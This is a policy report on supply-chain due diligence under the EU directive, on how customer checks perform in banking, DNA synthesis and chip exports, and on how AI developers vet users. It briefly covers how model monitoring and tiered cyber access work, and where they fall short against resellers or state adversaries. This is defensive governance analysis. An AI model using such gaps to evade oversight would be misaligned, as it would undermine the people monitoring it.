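The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, requires large companies to look for, prevent and end human rights abuses and environmental damage. A directive binds companies only once member states have turned it into national law. Before any deadline for doing so had passed, the EU amended this one through a package called Omnibus I, which entered into force on 18 March 2026, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026). The consolidated text of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) includes the changes.

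| | As adopted in 2024 | After Omnibus I |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in sales | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in sales |
| Start | In stages from July 2027 | July 2029 for all |
| Partner that does not stop serious harm | End the relationship as a last resort | Suspend it as a last resort |
| Limit on fines | At least 5% of worldwide sales | 3% of worldwide sales |
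| Liability to victims | A common EU rule | Left to national law |
| Plan for climate change | Required | Dropped |

The directive has had no measurable effect on abuses so far, since no company has to follow it before 2029. Its remaining requirements are still stricter than Section 1502 in one respect, because companies must try to stop the harm they find. It also covers more of the supply chain than the German act, which requires checks beyond direct suppliers only when a company has specific grounds for concern. During the negotiations, the EU considered limiting the duty to direct suppliers, but Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin warned that this would make it easier to route goods through places that hide their origin. The final text covers the whole upstream chain and lets companies put direct partners first only where the risks are equal.

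A phone maker would begin with public information, which would show that tantalum from Central Africa is high risk. It would then investigate that part of its supply chain in depth and question the firms closest to the problem, instead of surveying a thousand suppliers. If a firm has fewer than 5,000 employees, as a coltan exporter would, the phone maker may ask only for information that it cannot reasonably find elsewhere. Suppliers can keep trade secrets, but they cannot withhold the names of their own business partners or essential information about abuses if the phone maker can justify needing them. This might help with smelters that refuse to say where they buy.

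The directive also requires a company to consider, before suspending a supplier, whether suspension would do manifestly more harm than the abuse itself. If so, the company can keep the supplier, provided it can justify the decision to the regulator. This rule would have been useful in 2011, when buyers left mines that no militia controlled. But it does little to stop a company from avoiding the expense of checking a Congolese supplier by choosing an Australian one from the start. iwd expects even the reduced directive to push some European companies out of poor countries for this reason.

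To justify the cuts, the European Union cites a competitiveness report that called the due diligence framework "a major source of regulatory burden". The EU argues that the largest companies have the most influence over suppliers and the most money for checks. In the minerals trade, however, the most influential companies often had the supply chains that were hardest to trace. A law that covers few companies can still change a whole trade, as Section 1502 did, because those companies' demands pass from one supplier to the next. For the same reason, raising the threshold may spare small suppliers less paperwork than its supporters hope.

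Campaigners dispute that simplification was the real motive. In the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *ECCJ publishes preliminary legal analysis of watered-down CSDDD after final Council approval*, Nele Meyer, director of the European Coalition for Corporate Justice, blames lobbying by a handful of multinationals. She still calls the directive a critical, "if compromised", step forward.

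Omnibus I also made it easier for Germany to narrow its own law. The directive says it cannot be used to justify reducing existing protection of human rights or the environment, a provision that opponents of the German plan could once have relied on. The amended version adds that countries may still adjust their due diligence laws, "in particular their scope", to match the directive. That seems to permit the coalition's plan, although a court may have to decide how far the permission goes.

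### Does the duty follow a product to its user?

Under the nonbinding UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011, companies should look for harm both upstream and downstream. John Ruggie, who wrote the principles, explained in a letter that a company can cause harm, contribute to it, or be linked to it without contributing, and that its responsibility differs in each case (Ruggie (2016)). For example, a firm that sells software for breaking into phones contributes to abuse if it helps a police force target journalists, and it should stop and help repair the damage. If the police misuse an ordinary copy against the firm's wishes, the firm is linked to the abuse and should use whatever influence it has, such as withholding updates.

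The EU directive is narrower, covering a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". Upstream, the chain includes everything from design to raw materials. Downstream, it includes only the distribution, transport and storage of a product by partners working for the company or on its behalf. The chain therefore excludes the police force that uses the phone-hacking software's servers, though it could include a lorry driver who delivers them.

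The exclusion is broadest for weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses, which are among the most dangerous products. Once a government has authorised their export, even their distribution is no longer part of the chain. Lawmakers may have thought that the export licence already dealt with the risk, but a licence is a government's decision about a sale, and the company may learn of abuses years later.

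The UN human rights office had asked for a different result in its *Final Call for Alignment of the EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2023), which argued that companies should deal with their most severe risks first, wherever in the chain they occur, including when other people use their products. Campaigners made this case for technology in particular. *CSDDD downstream impacts of technology* said that spyware firms have little obligation to examine repeat customers, and named generative AI among the products whose sellers do not carry out know-your-customer checks focused on human rights. It also observed that technology companies stay in contact with customers after a sale. This is a good reason to treat software differently from cement, which its maker has no practical way to follow.

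The duty may still cover some harm from the use of a product. BSR, a consultancy on sustainable business, reads the European Commission's guidance as covering harm that a product does because of the company's own decisions. Its examples include designing an AI system to avoid biased results and selling surveillance software to a buyer who is likely to use it for persecution. On this reading, the sale is part of the seller's own operations, so the narrow definition of the chain does not exclude it. In a later analysis, BSR says it is "not entirely clear" how far the duty covers customers' misuse.

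The argument is more convincing for design than for sales. A developer clearly controls how it builds a model. But if every sale counted as the seller's own operation, the law would also cover whatever the buyer did next, and lawmakers would have had little reason to limit the downstream chain to distribution, transport and storage. A court might hold a company responsible for a sale only when it had strong grounds to expect abuse. That would discourage companies from deliberately ignoring warning signs in extreme cases, but it would not require them to check their customers routinely.

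The directive would thus require a frontier AI developer to do a good deal of checking on its suppliers but little on its users. It covers an American developer if its sales in the EU exceed €1.5 billion in two consecutive years, regardless of how many people it employs. A European developer must also have more than 5,000 employees. A covered developer would have to look into how the workers who label its training data are treated and where the minerals in its servers come from. It might also have to look into an authorised reseller, if a court decided that access to a model is a product and that the reseller distributes it on the developer's behalf. Even then, the directive would not cover what the reseller's customers ask the model to do.

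BSR notes that the EU's separate law on sustainability reporting does cover harm from customers' use and misuse of products. After Omnibus I, that law applies to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in sales. A company may therefore have to report how customers misuse its product even if the directive does not clearly require it to prevent that misuse.

The EU could still widen the duty. The Commission must report by July 2031 on whether to revise the definition of the chain of activities and whether to bring back the lower size thresholds. Member states can act sooner, because Omnibus I allows national due diligence rules for specific products, services or situations. The EU added this exception to address newly emerging risks, but ruled out national rules for an entire sector. A country could probably require sellers of phone-hacking software to check their customers,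 but only the EU could impose a due diligence duty on the whole technology industry.

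## How well do customer checks work in banking, DNA synthesis and chip exports?

Customer checks give investigators useful records and deter some obviously dangerous customers. But they stop only a small part of the crime they target, and firms often treat risky new customers much like safe ones. Most of the evidence comes from banking, where the checks are oldest. Sellers of synthetic DNA and AI chips have been checking customers for less time, and their checks have similar gaps.

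### How a bank checks a customer

Since 1970 US banks have had to keep records of their customers' transactions and report cash transactions above $10,000. As Judge and Kashyap (2024) recount in *Anti-Money Laundering*, banks long resisted a duty to look into the customers themselves, and Congress imposed it after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Most countries now have similar rules because the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the leading economies set up in 1989, writes common standards and publicly rates each country.

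Suppose a furniture importer asks for a bank account. The bank confirms that the company exists and verifies the applicant's identity. It then identifies the beneficial owners, which in the US means anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of the company and one person who runs it. Without this step, a criminal could put a friend's name on the papers. Next, the bank rates the company's risk by its country, line of business and the money it expects to move. A high rating should lead to more questions, such as how the owner became rich. The FATF calls this the "risk-based approach".

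Once the account is open, the bank compares payments with what the customer told it to expect. If the importer predicted $40,000 a month but receives $900,000 from a mining company and sends it abroad the same day, an employee investigates. If she finds no good explanation, the bank sends a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, without telling the customer. The report is not proof of a crime, and the bank may keep the account open.

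### Who will sell an anonymous company?

A criminal can defeat these checks with a shell company, which has no real business, if nobody has verified who owns it. Corporate service providers set up shell companies for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, and FATF standards require them to identify the buyer. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers in 2010–11 and again in 2020–21 to test whether providers do this. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rounds.

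In the first round, the researchers invented 21 consultants from different countries and sent 7,146 emails to almost 3,800 providers. Each consultant said he wanted to set up a company to limit his liability, lower his taxes and keep his affairs confidential, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents he had to send.

| Provider's response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
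| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Wanted certified photo ID (full compliance) | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Wanted photo ID without certification (partial compliance) | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Wanted no photo ID (non-compliance) | 8.7% | 10.0% |

In the first round, 22 per cent of the providers that replied asked for no identification. Among those willing to sell, the share was about 30 per cent in the first round and about 40 per cent in the second. The second search for providers was more thorough, and the trade had changed in the meantime, so the rise does not prove that checks got worse. But checks had not visibly improved after a decade of new ownership rules.

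Providers in rich countries did worse than those in offshore centres. On average, a buyer would have had to email more than 25 offshore providers to find one that did not ask for identification, but only about ten in OECD countries, many of which had helped write the rules. American providers ignored most of the emails, but in 274 of the 336 replies that offered to set up a company (82%), they asked for no identification.

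Official ratings would not have revealed this. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, compared the FATF's ratings of each country with the replies to 2,161 requests. Ratings for the two standards on checking customers predicted almost nothing about what firms did, and the rating for the standard on company ownership explained less than 4 per cent of the variation. The researchers later surveyed firms and found that roughly 70 per cent did not know the standards existed.

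Some of the first-round emails suggested that the customer was risky. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) report in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* that providers were less likely to offer an anonymous company when the customer seemed linked to terrorism, but also less likely to ask for proper documents. Some providers apparently dealt with the risk by ending the conversation instead of checking the customer. Hints of corruption and offers to pay extra also reduced compliance, the opposite of what the risk-based approach requires.

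### Banks and risky strangers

Banks are larger and more closely supervised than these providers, so one would expect them to do better. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes how the same three researchers tested this by setting up a dozen real shell companies and emailing 5,000 banks to ask for accounts. Companies from Australia and New Zealand represented low risk, those from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh suggested corruption, and those from Pakistan suggested terrorist financing. Others came from tax havens. The emails gave the companies' revenue as more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

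*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) found that banks "only marginally differentiated—if they differentiated at all" between high- and low-risk customers. Banks more often refused customers who appeared to pose a terrorism risk, but did not ask them for more proof. About a third of the banks that asked for identity documents did not specify that these had to be the beneficial owner's, so an employee's passport might have been enough.

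The researchers think that banks follow a fixed routine for new accounts. A routine is cheap and easy to audit, but it leaves little room for the judgment that the rules require. Greed does not explain the results well, because the promise of $30 million in revenue attracted no more interest from banks than the promise of $500,000.

These results have limits. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), an early draft of the study, reports that banks answered only 22.7 per cent of the emails. Some of the banks that didn't reply may have been screening out risk, although about three-quarters of them had also ignored a harmless enquiry sent beforehand. Banks might also have asked for more before opening an account. This is less of a concern with the company providers, because Sharman had earlier taken 45 such purchases to the final step and no provider changed its demands.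 Neither experiment tested what happens after an account opens, when a bank can monitor transactions.

### What the checks catch, and what they cost

US firms filed just over 60,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996 and 3.6 million in 2022. Judge and Kashyap cannot tell how much of this growth reflects more fraud or better detection, and how much comes from firms protecting themselves by reporting anything doubtful. In 2014, EU authorities further investigated only about one in ten reports, according to Europol figures cited by the law firm Beltrami & Company.

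Investigators do use the reports. The GAO surveyed staff at six US law enforcement agencies, and 72 per cent had used bank reports in existing investigations between 2015 and 2018. The tax authority's criminal investigators said the main suspect appeared in these reports in 83 per cent of the cases they recommended for prosecution over three years. This second figure is weaker evidence, because banks file so many reports that a suspect might well appear in one even if it contributed nothing to the case.

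Authorities recover very little criminal money. The UN estimated in 2011 that they capture 0.2 per cent of it worldwide. Between 2010 and 2014, EU countries froze 2.2 per cent of estimated criminal proceeds and confiscated 1.1 per cent, according to Statewatch's *Crime pays well, says Europol report* (2016). The confiscation rate was still below 2 per cent when European justice ministers met in January 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%*.

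The checks cost far more than they recover. Judge and Kashyap cite an estimate that worldwide spending on financial crime compliance was $274 billion in 2022, from a survey by LexisNexis, which sells compliance tools. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, calculates that the costs are more than a hundred times the money recovered. He warns in his abstract, quoted in The Jolly Contrarian's *Anti-money laundering*, that the data are "poorly validated" and the findings "cannot be definitive".

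The share of criminal money that police recover is also a poor measure of success, because the checks are meant to deter crime as well. Suppose criminals earn $100 billion a year and the police seize $1 billion. If better checks halved those earnings and the police then seized $500 million of the remaining $50 billion, the recovery rate would still be 1 per cent. The low rates do show that most criminals who make money keep it, but nobody has measured how much crime the checks deter.

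American regulators have accepted part of the criticism. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed letting banks move staff from low-risk to high-risk customers, and the Treasury Secretary complained that Washington had measured success by "the volume of paperwork". Banks might not use that freedom to look harder at risky customers, since the experiments suggest that they mostly just accept or refuse such customers.

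### De-risking

Banks often refuse whole groups of customers, a form of over-compliance that they call de-risking. A bank may earn only a few thousand dollars a year in fees from a firm that sends migrants' wages to Somalia, while a single missed terrorist payment could bring a huge fine. In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, the largest serving Somalia, that it would close their accounts. Like the mineral buyers who withdrew from eastern Congo, Barclays could drop these firms without believing that most of them were dishonest.

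Charities working in war zones have the same problem. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of US charities that worked abroad reported trouble with banks. Delayed transfers were the most common complaint, and far fewer charities had lost an account.

Poor and small countries can lose their banking links too. Their banks rely on correspondents, larger foreign banks that handle their international payments. The number of active correspondent banks worldwide fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, according to the Bank for International Settlements. Rules against money laundering caused only some of this decline, since banks also left markets that earned them too little. The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking named profitability as the main factor, but the cost of customer checks helps make small customers unprofitable.

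De-risking may also make crime harder to detect. A family that cannot use a regulated transfer firm may send cash with a traveller, and no bank will see the payment. Judge and Kashyap describe a conflict between catching criminals, protecting civil liberties and giving people access to banks. But they think the present system could improve a good deal before it had to sacrifice one of these aims for another.

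### DNA synthesis

Companies that make DNA to order supply laboratories working on medicines, crops and medical tests. A careful company screens both the order and the customer. It compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a match, a specialist considers whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the sequence. A vaccine laboratory may well have such a reason, so the company also has to confirm that the laboratory exists and that the person ordering works there.

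Governments have relied mainly on voluntary standards and conditions on public money to get DNA synthesis companies to check their customers. Large producers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and promised to screen their orders and customers. A US framework issued in 2024 told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but it did not bind private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, a deadline they missed. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, which need approval from the European Parliament and member states.

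In the best-known published test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent 38 DNA synthesis providers orders that should have caused concern. They reported in 2024 that 36 had filled them. One test cannot measure how the whole industry handles its orders, but carelessness at a few firms would not explain that result. Screening costs money, so where it is voluntary, a company that skips it can charge less.

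### AI chips

The US has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has changed the details several times. A company that wants to export controlled chips has to consider who will receive them (the end-user check) and what for (the end-use check). The exporter checks whether the buyer is on government lists of barred organisations, may ask the buyer to sign a statement about its plans, and looks for warning signs, such as an order that does not fit the buyer's business. US officials sometimes visit the buyer later to see whether the chips are still there.

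Many AI chips have reached China despite export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about where chips go after the first sale.

Prosecutors have described a trade that depends on intermediaries. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they misled server suppliers about who would use the equipment. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's AI chips. In March 2026 it charged three people with diverting AI servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. Two of these cases are charges rather than convictions, and prosecutions cannot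 establish what share of smuggling the authorities catch. But the cases show that a manufacturer can check its own customer and still not know who ends up with the chips.

### What made checks work better

Checks work better when every seller has a legal duty to make them and expects someone to enforce it. Offshore company providers probably did better than American ones because foreign governments had threatened to blacklist the offshore providers' home countries, whereas many US providers had no regulator. When the duty is uneven, criminals can move to less supervised firms. Judge and Kashyap report that banks have their own supervisors, while money-transfer firms answer to the tax authority, whose supervision is weak. US investment advisers will not have to run anti-money-laundering programmes until 2028.

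Shared information helps because each firm sees only its own customers. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FinCEN told banks which signs of sanctions evasion to look for. It later analysed 7,000 reports and found 454 that described transactions linked to Russian oligarchs, officials and people under sanctions. Most of the 454 cited its guidance. Shared information can be unreliable, though. Britain's public register of company owners accepted entries without proof, including a Mr Jesus Christ whose country of residence was "Heaven".

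The US had planned its own database of company owners, which banks hoped to use in their checks. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* that FinCEN ended that plan in August 2026 by permanently exempting American companies from reporting their owners. In November, FinCEN proposed to stop requiring banks to verify a business customer's owners again each time the customer opens another account. Companies and similar bodies open about 5.46 million accounts a year by FinCEN's count, according to Gayed (2026) in *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*. Dropping a repeated form may do little harm, but without a database a bank has fewer ways to notice that a company has new owners.

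Sellers are easier to supervise when there are few of them. Findley and his colleagues had to search the web for firms that set up companies because no complete list existed, and a regulator would have the same difficulty. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, so the first sale is easy to locate, but that advantage shrinks with every distributor that resells the chips.

Monitoring after the sale may matter most, because it can correct a mistake made at the start. A bank that misjudges the furniture importer can still notice the $900,000 payment and close the account, but a DNA company cannot recall what it has shipped. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim argue that an exporter cannot take chips back or control their use, whereas a cloud company that rents out access to them can see how much computing power each customer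 uses and cut it off. Similarly, an AI developer can monitor and cut off access through an API but cannot recall released weights or control their use.

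## What do AI companies and governments already require about who uses a model?

Most checks on who uses a frontier model come from the companies' own rules. Anthropic and OpenAI ask some customers for identity documents and reserve their models' strongest hacking abilities for people they have vetted. The main AI laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois cover safety plans, documentation and incident reports rather than customers' identities.

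### Who has to show a passport

Anthropic and OpenAI ask only some customers for documents. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic may ask when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine account checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. An individual must then photograph a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone who represents an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. A contractor, Persona, stores the images, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

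OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a similar procedure for certain products and models. OpenAI may compare a company's details with official business or tax records and screen it for risk. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, so a banned customer cannot use the same passport for a new company. A customer that fails verification gets no detailed explanation but keeps any access it already had. This limits the harm to honest customers who fail because of a problem such as a blurred passport photo, but it lets suspicious customers keep their access too.

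Banks also have to identify a company's beneficial owners. The document lists that Anthropic and OpenAI publish do not mention owners. Either company may identify owners in other ways, but a shell company with a genuine registration number and a cooperative employee could probably supply everything on those lists.

### Bans by country and by owner

Anthropic bans some customers because of who owns them. Its terms had long excluded users in certain countries, including China, but Chinese companies could get access through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 the company closed that route by excluding any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported country, wherever it operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that this includes any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies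 based in such countries.

Anthropic would refuse a software firm in Singapore if two Chinese companies each owned 30 per cent of it, because their combined 60 per cent would exceed the ownership threshold. If each owned 20 per cent, the firm would fall below the threshold, but Anthropic could still exclude it if the owners controlled it in some other way. To apply the rule, Anthropic has to know who owns the firm and who owns those owners, and American companies no longer have to report this to the US government.

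Anthropic gives two reasons for excluding Chinese-owned companies: Chinese law can compel them to share data or help the intelligence services, and they could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to improve rival models through distillation. Neither reason depends on what a particular customer does, so the exclusion also covers, for example, a Chinese-owned firm in Germany that writes software for dentists. Similarly, buyers stopped buying from Congolese mines that no militia taxed. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, OpenAI does not offer its products in China either, though some people there use tools that disguise their location.

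The bans also apply to customers' customers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* allow a business and its users to use the models only in line with Anthropic's usage policy and list of supported regions. An app maker therefore accepts responsibility for users Anthropic may never identify.

### Fewer safeguards for vetted users

Security firms and attackers may send a model the same requests, so developers have set up trusted-access programmes that give vetted users a model with fewer safeguards.

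Anthropic released one model in two versions on 9 June 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the public version, Fable 5, passed requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. The other version, Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, it went at first only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defending important software, and a US export control order intervened three days after the release. OpenAI has an equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber. The software security site AppSec Santa (2026) reports that from 30 April OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders.

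In October 2026 Anthropic reorganised its vetting into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming that a weakness is real | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a weakness | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
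| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Applicants for the upper tiers must prove more than their identity. A firm that tests other companies' security needs a recognised credential, such as a testing accreditation. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and show a recent contract, test report or client reference with confidential parts removed. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public register, and says a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough. A criminal could buy a year-old shell company cheaply, but would find it harder to get two certified testers to lend their names.

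The applicant vouches for some of its own safeguards, including background checks on staff, and Anthropic's software enforces others. For example, if an organisation exceeds its number of approved users in the upper tiers, all its teams lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Some uses, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden in every tier.

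An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also gives reasons for refusing an organisation. Anthropic may be unable to confirm what the organisation does, or may fear that a government could force the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence services or police. Members of Project Glasswing moved into the top tier without a new review for current models.

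In the blog post *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares Anthropic's scheme to a bank's enhanced checks on risky customers. The comparison is fair because Anthropic asks for more evidence as the risk rises, though banks hardly did so in the experiments with shell companies. But credentials that prove someone is a competent security tester don't prove that they will test only systems they have permission to attack.

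Vetting also gives developers power over cybersecurity defenders. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. A security firm could lose clients if it loses access and its competitors keep theirs. A refused applicant's main recourse is to reapply after seven days.

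Products can spread a model's benefits without giving more people direct access to it. Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that business customers could use Mythos 5 inside a tool that scans their own code and suggests fixes.

### Who can see a request

Suppose an accountant uses a small software company's app, which accesses Claude through Google's cloud. The company knows her account and receives her question, but Anthropic may know only that the request came from one of Google's customers.

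How much the developer sees depends on the cloud company. To join the verification programme through one of Google's services, a customer has to link its project to Anthropic and switch on data sharing for each model and location it uses. This suggests that Anthropic would not otherwise receive the data it needs to monitor that customer. In October, Amazon's Bedrock service did not yet support human review of automatic safety warnings, which the programme normally requires, so Anthropic admitted Bedrock customers only if they already had an exemption from its data retention rules.

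Anthropic itself checks users who want special access through apps that other companies run. The user gets a link from the app's maker, signs in with Anthropic and goes through the checks there. In the mineral trade, this would be like a miner registering directly with the phone maker.

Anthropic also requires approved organisations to get separate permission for each service they sell. A security firm may get approval if its own staff run the model and give clients only the finished report. It may also get approval for a defensive product whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw answers. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. A reseller could use such a product to hide thousands of unknown users behind one approved account, so the company excludes these products instead of trying to check every user.

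Knowing who sent a request is of limited use once the request has been deleted. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default. With OpenAI's approval, customers can have their content left out of those logs or have nothing stored. Google's standard period is 90 days, or 60 days for designated models, including Mythos and Fable. US banks, by comparison, must keep most required records for five years. If the police asked OpenAI in March about a customer's request from 10 January, the default log would have expired on 9 February.

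Companies have good reasons to want no storage, since their requests may contain patients' records or unreleased code. A provider can still filter requests as they arrive, but it cannot review them later if a pattern emerges. Anthropic requires storage for everyone in its verification programme, except organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. Some of the users subject to the fewest safeguards may therefore also leave the fewest records. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, but this was not generally available in early December 2026.

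### What is already technically possible

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, lists 20 ways of monitoring or controlling a model while people use it. He rates 15 of them as deployable, which means at least one major provider already sells the underlying technology. They include counting each customer's use, tracing requests to an account, limiting how much a customer can ask for, filtering answers and shutting off access.

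The rating does not mean that the methods would satisfy a regulator. Ansari says that tracing requests to an account falls short of full KYC, because a provider can verify that a login is genuine without knowing who the user is. He also tested each method against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of skill with four roles, such as user or developer. Account tracing was relevant to six, and was adequate against two of them, partly adequate against two and inadequate against two.

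Three of the five methods that are not ready would let an outsider confirm what a provider had run without trusting the provider. One uses a sealed section of a chip that certifies which program it ran, and Ansari expects it to be ready within two or three years. Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer are probably five to ten years away. Until then, a regulator checking whether a company monitors its customers has to rely on the company's records or send an auditor, as buyers do with smelters.

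These ratings are one researcher's judgment, based mainly on vendors' documents as of May 2026. A second person rated seven of the methods, agreed on five, and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two. Ansari's broader conclusion, which is more secure than any single rating, is that the methods work reasonably well if the company running the model cooperates and the user is not very skilled, but that none is adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

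### What the AI laws require

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A developer must give documentation to companies that build on its model, covering what the model can do, where it fails and which uses the developer allows. This resembles mineral tracing in reverse, because information passes from the source towards the user. The Act does not require an app maker to tell the developer who the app's customers are.

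Developers of the most capable models have further duties. They can meet these by signing a code of practice, which requires a written framework for managing severe risks. The code mentions limiting access to vetted users as one possible safety measure, but developers can choose others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish such a framework. The law allows fines of up to $1 million for violations, although what counts as a violation is unclear.

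New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. None of these duties requires developers to ask customers for their names.

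The frameworks could still make customer checks binding. If a developer promised in its framework to verify everyone who uses its strongest model for security work, California could in principle fine it for failing to do so. But developers choose what their frameworks promise. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management and found a median score of 18 per cent, with Anthropic scoring highest at 34 per cent. Many commitments contained phrases such as "as appropriate", and it would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise to check customers "as appropriate". The audits under Section 1502 had a similar weakness.

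### The plan for cloud companies

The US government came closer to requiring identity checks for cloud computing than for AI models. In January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia broke into government networks, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules that would make American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities. Industry resisted, and the work stalled.

Egan and Heim applied the idea to AI in their 2023 proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Microsoft had already suggested something similar, but Egan and Heim worked out how a scheme might operate. It would cover only customers who rented about as much computing power as it took to train GPT-4, a leading model at the time. One estimate put the cost of that training at $50 million. Cloud companies charge for chips by the hour, so they could calculate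 how much computing power a customer had used from their bills, without looking at the customer's data.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposes that a customer approaching the threshold would have to name its directors and beneficial owners, explain its purpose and say whether it would rent the computing power on to others. The cloud company would verify the answers, watch for changes in use and report high-risk customers to the government. The paper also anticipates that customers would split a large project between several cloud companies to stay below the threshold, as bank customers split cash deposits to stay below $10,000. Cloud companies could catch this by sharing information, but US competition law may restrict that.

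The proposal explicitly excluded the use of finished models, and its computing threshold would not work well for checks on use. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that only a handful of customers would need checking, but a request for help with a weapon takes very little and arrives among a vast number of harmless requests. Checks on use need another trigger, such as the capability a customer wants, which is the one Anthropic's tiers use.

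In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that combined the 2021 order with President Biden's order on AI. Under the proposal, as Allison and Triolo (2024) describe it in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, cloud companies would have had to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and identify their beneficial owners. They would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models, including resellers' customers. The government could then have ordered the cloud companies to close an account.

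The department hoped to finish the rule by the end of 2024 but did not. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports on AI training. Trump's own 2021 order was a separate basis for the identity checks, so the department could in principle have gone ahead with those alone.

Congress has considered a different approach in the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government apply export controls to chips used over the internet. A Chinese company might then need a licence to rent a chip that it cannot legally buy. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it also needed the Senate's approval. Cloud companies could hardly comply without finding out who their customers are, although the bill does not set up a KYC scheme.

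### The OECD brings the minerals method to AI

The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* came out in February 2026 at a summit in India. According to the OECD, all its members, 17 other governments and the EU support it. Like the minerals guidance, it is voluntary. It also covers harm through a company's business relationships, whereas most other AI risk frameworks concentrate on the company's own systems.

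The OECD guidance divides companies into three groups. The first supplies inputs and includes data labellers, investors, chip makers and cloud companies. The second designs, builds, deploys or operates AI systems, and the third uses them, in any industry. A company can belong to more than one group. The guidance excludes mining for the metals in AI hardware because the OECD covers it separately, so a developer that wanted to examine both the minerals in its servers and the use of its models would need both documents.

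For a frontier developer dealing with its customers, the OECD's six steps could look like this:

| Step | What a developer might do |
|---|---|
| Adopt a policy | Write limits on use into contracts with customers and resellers |
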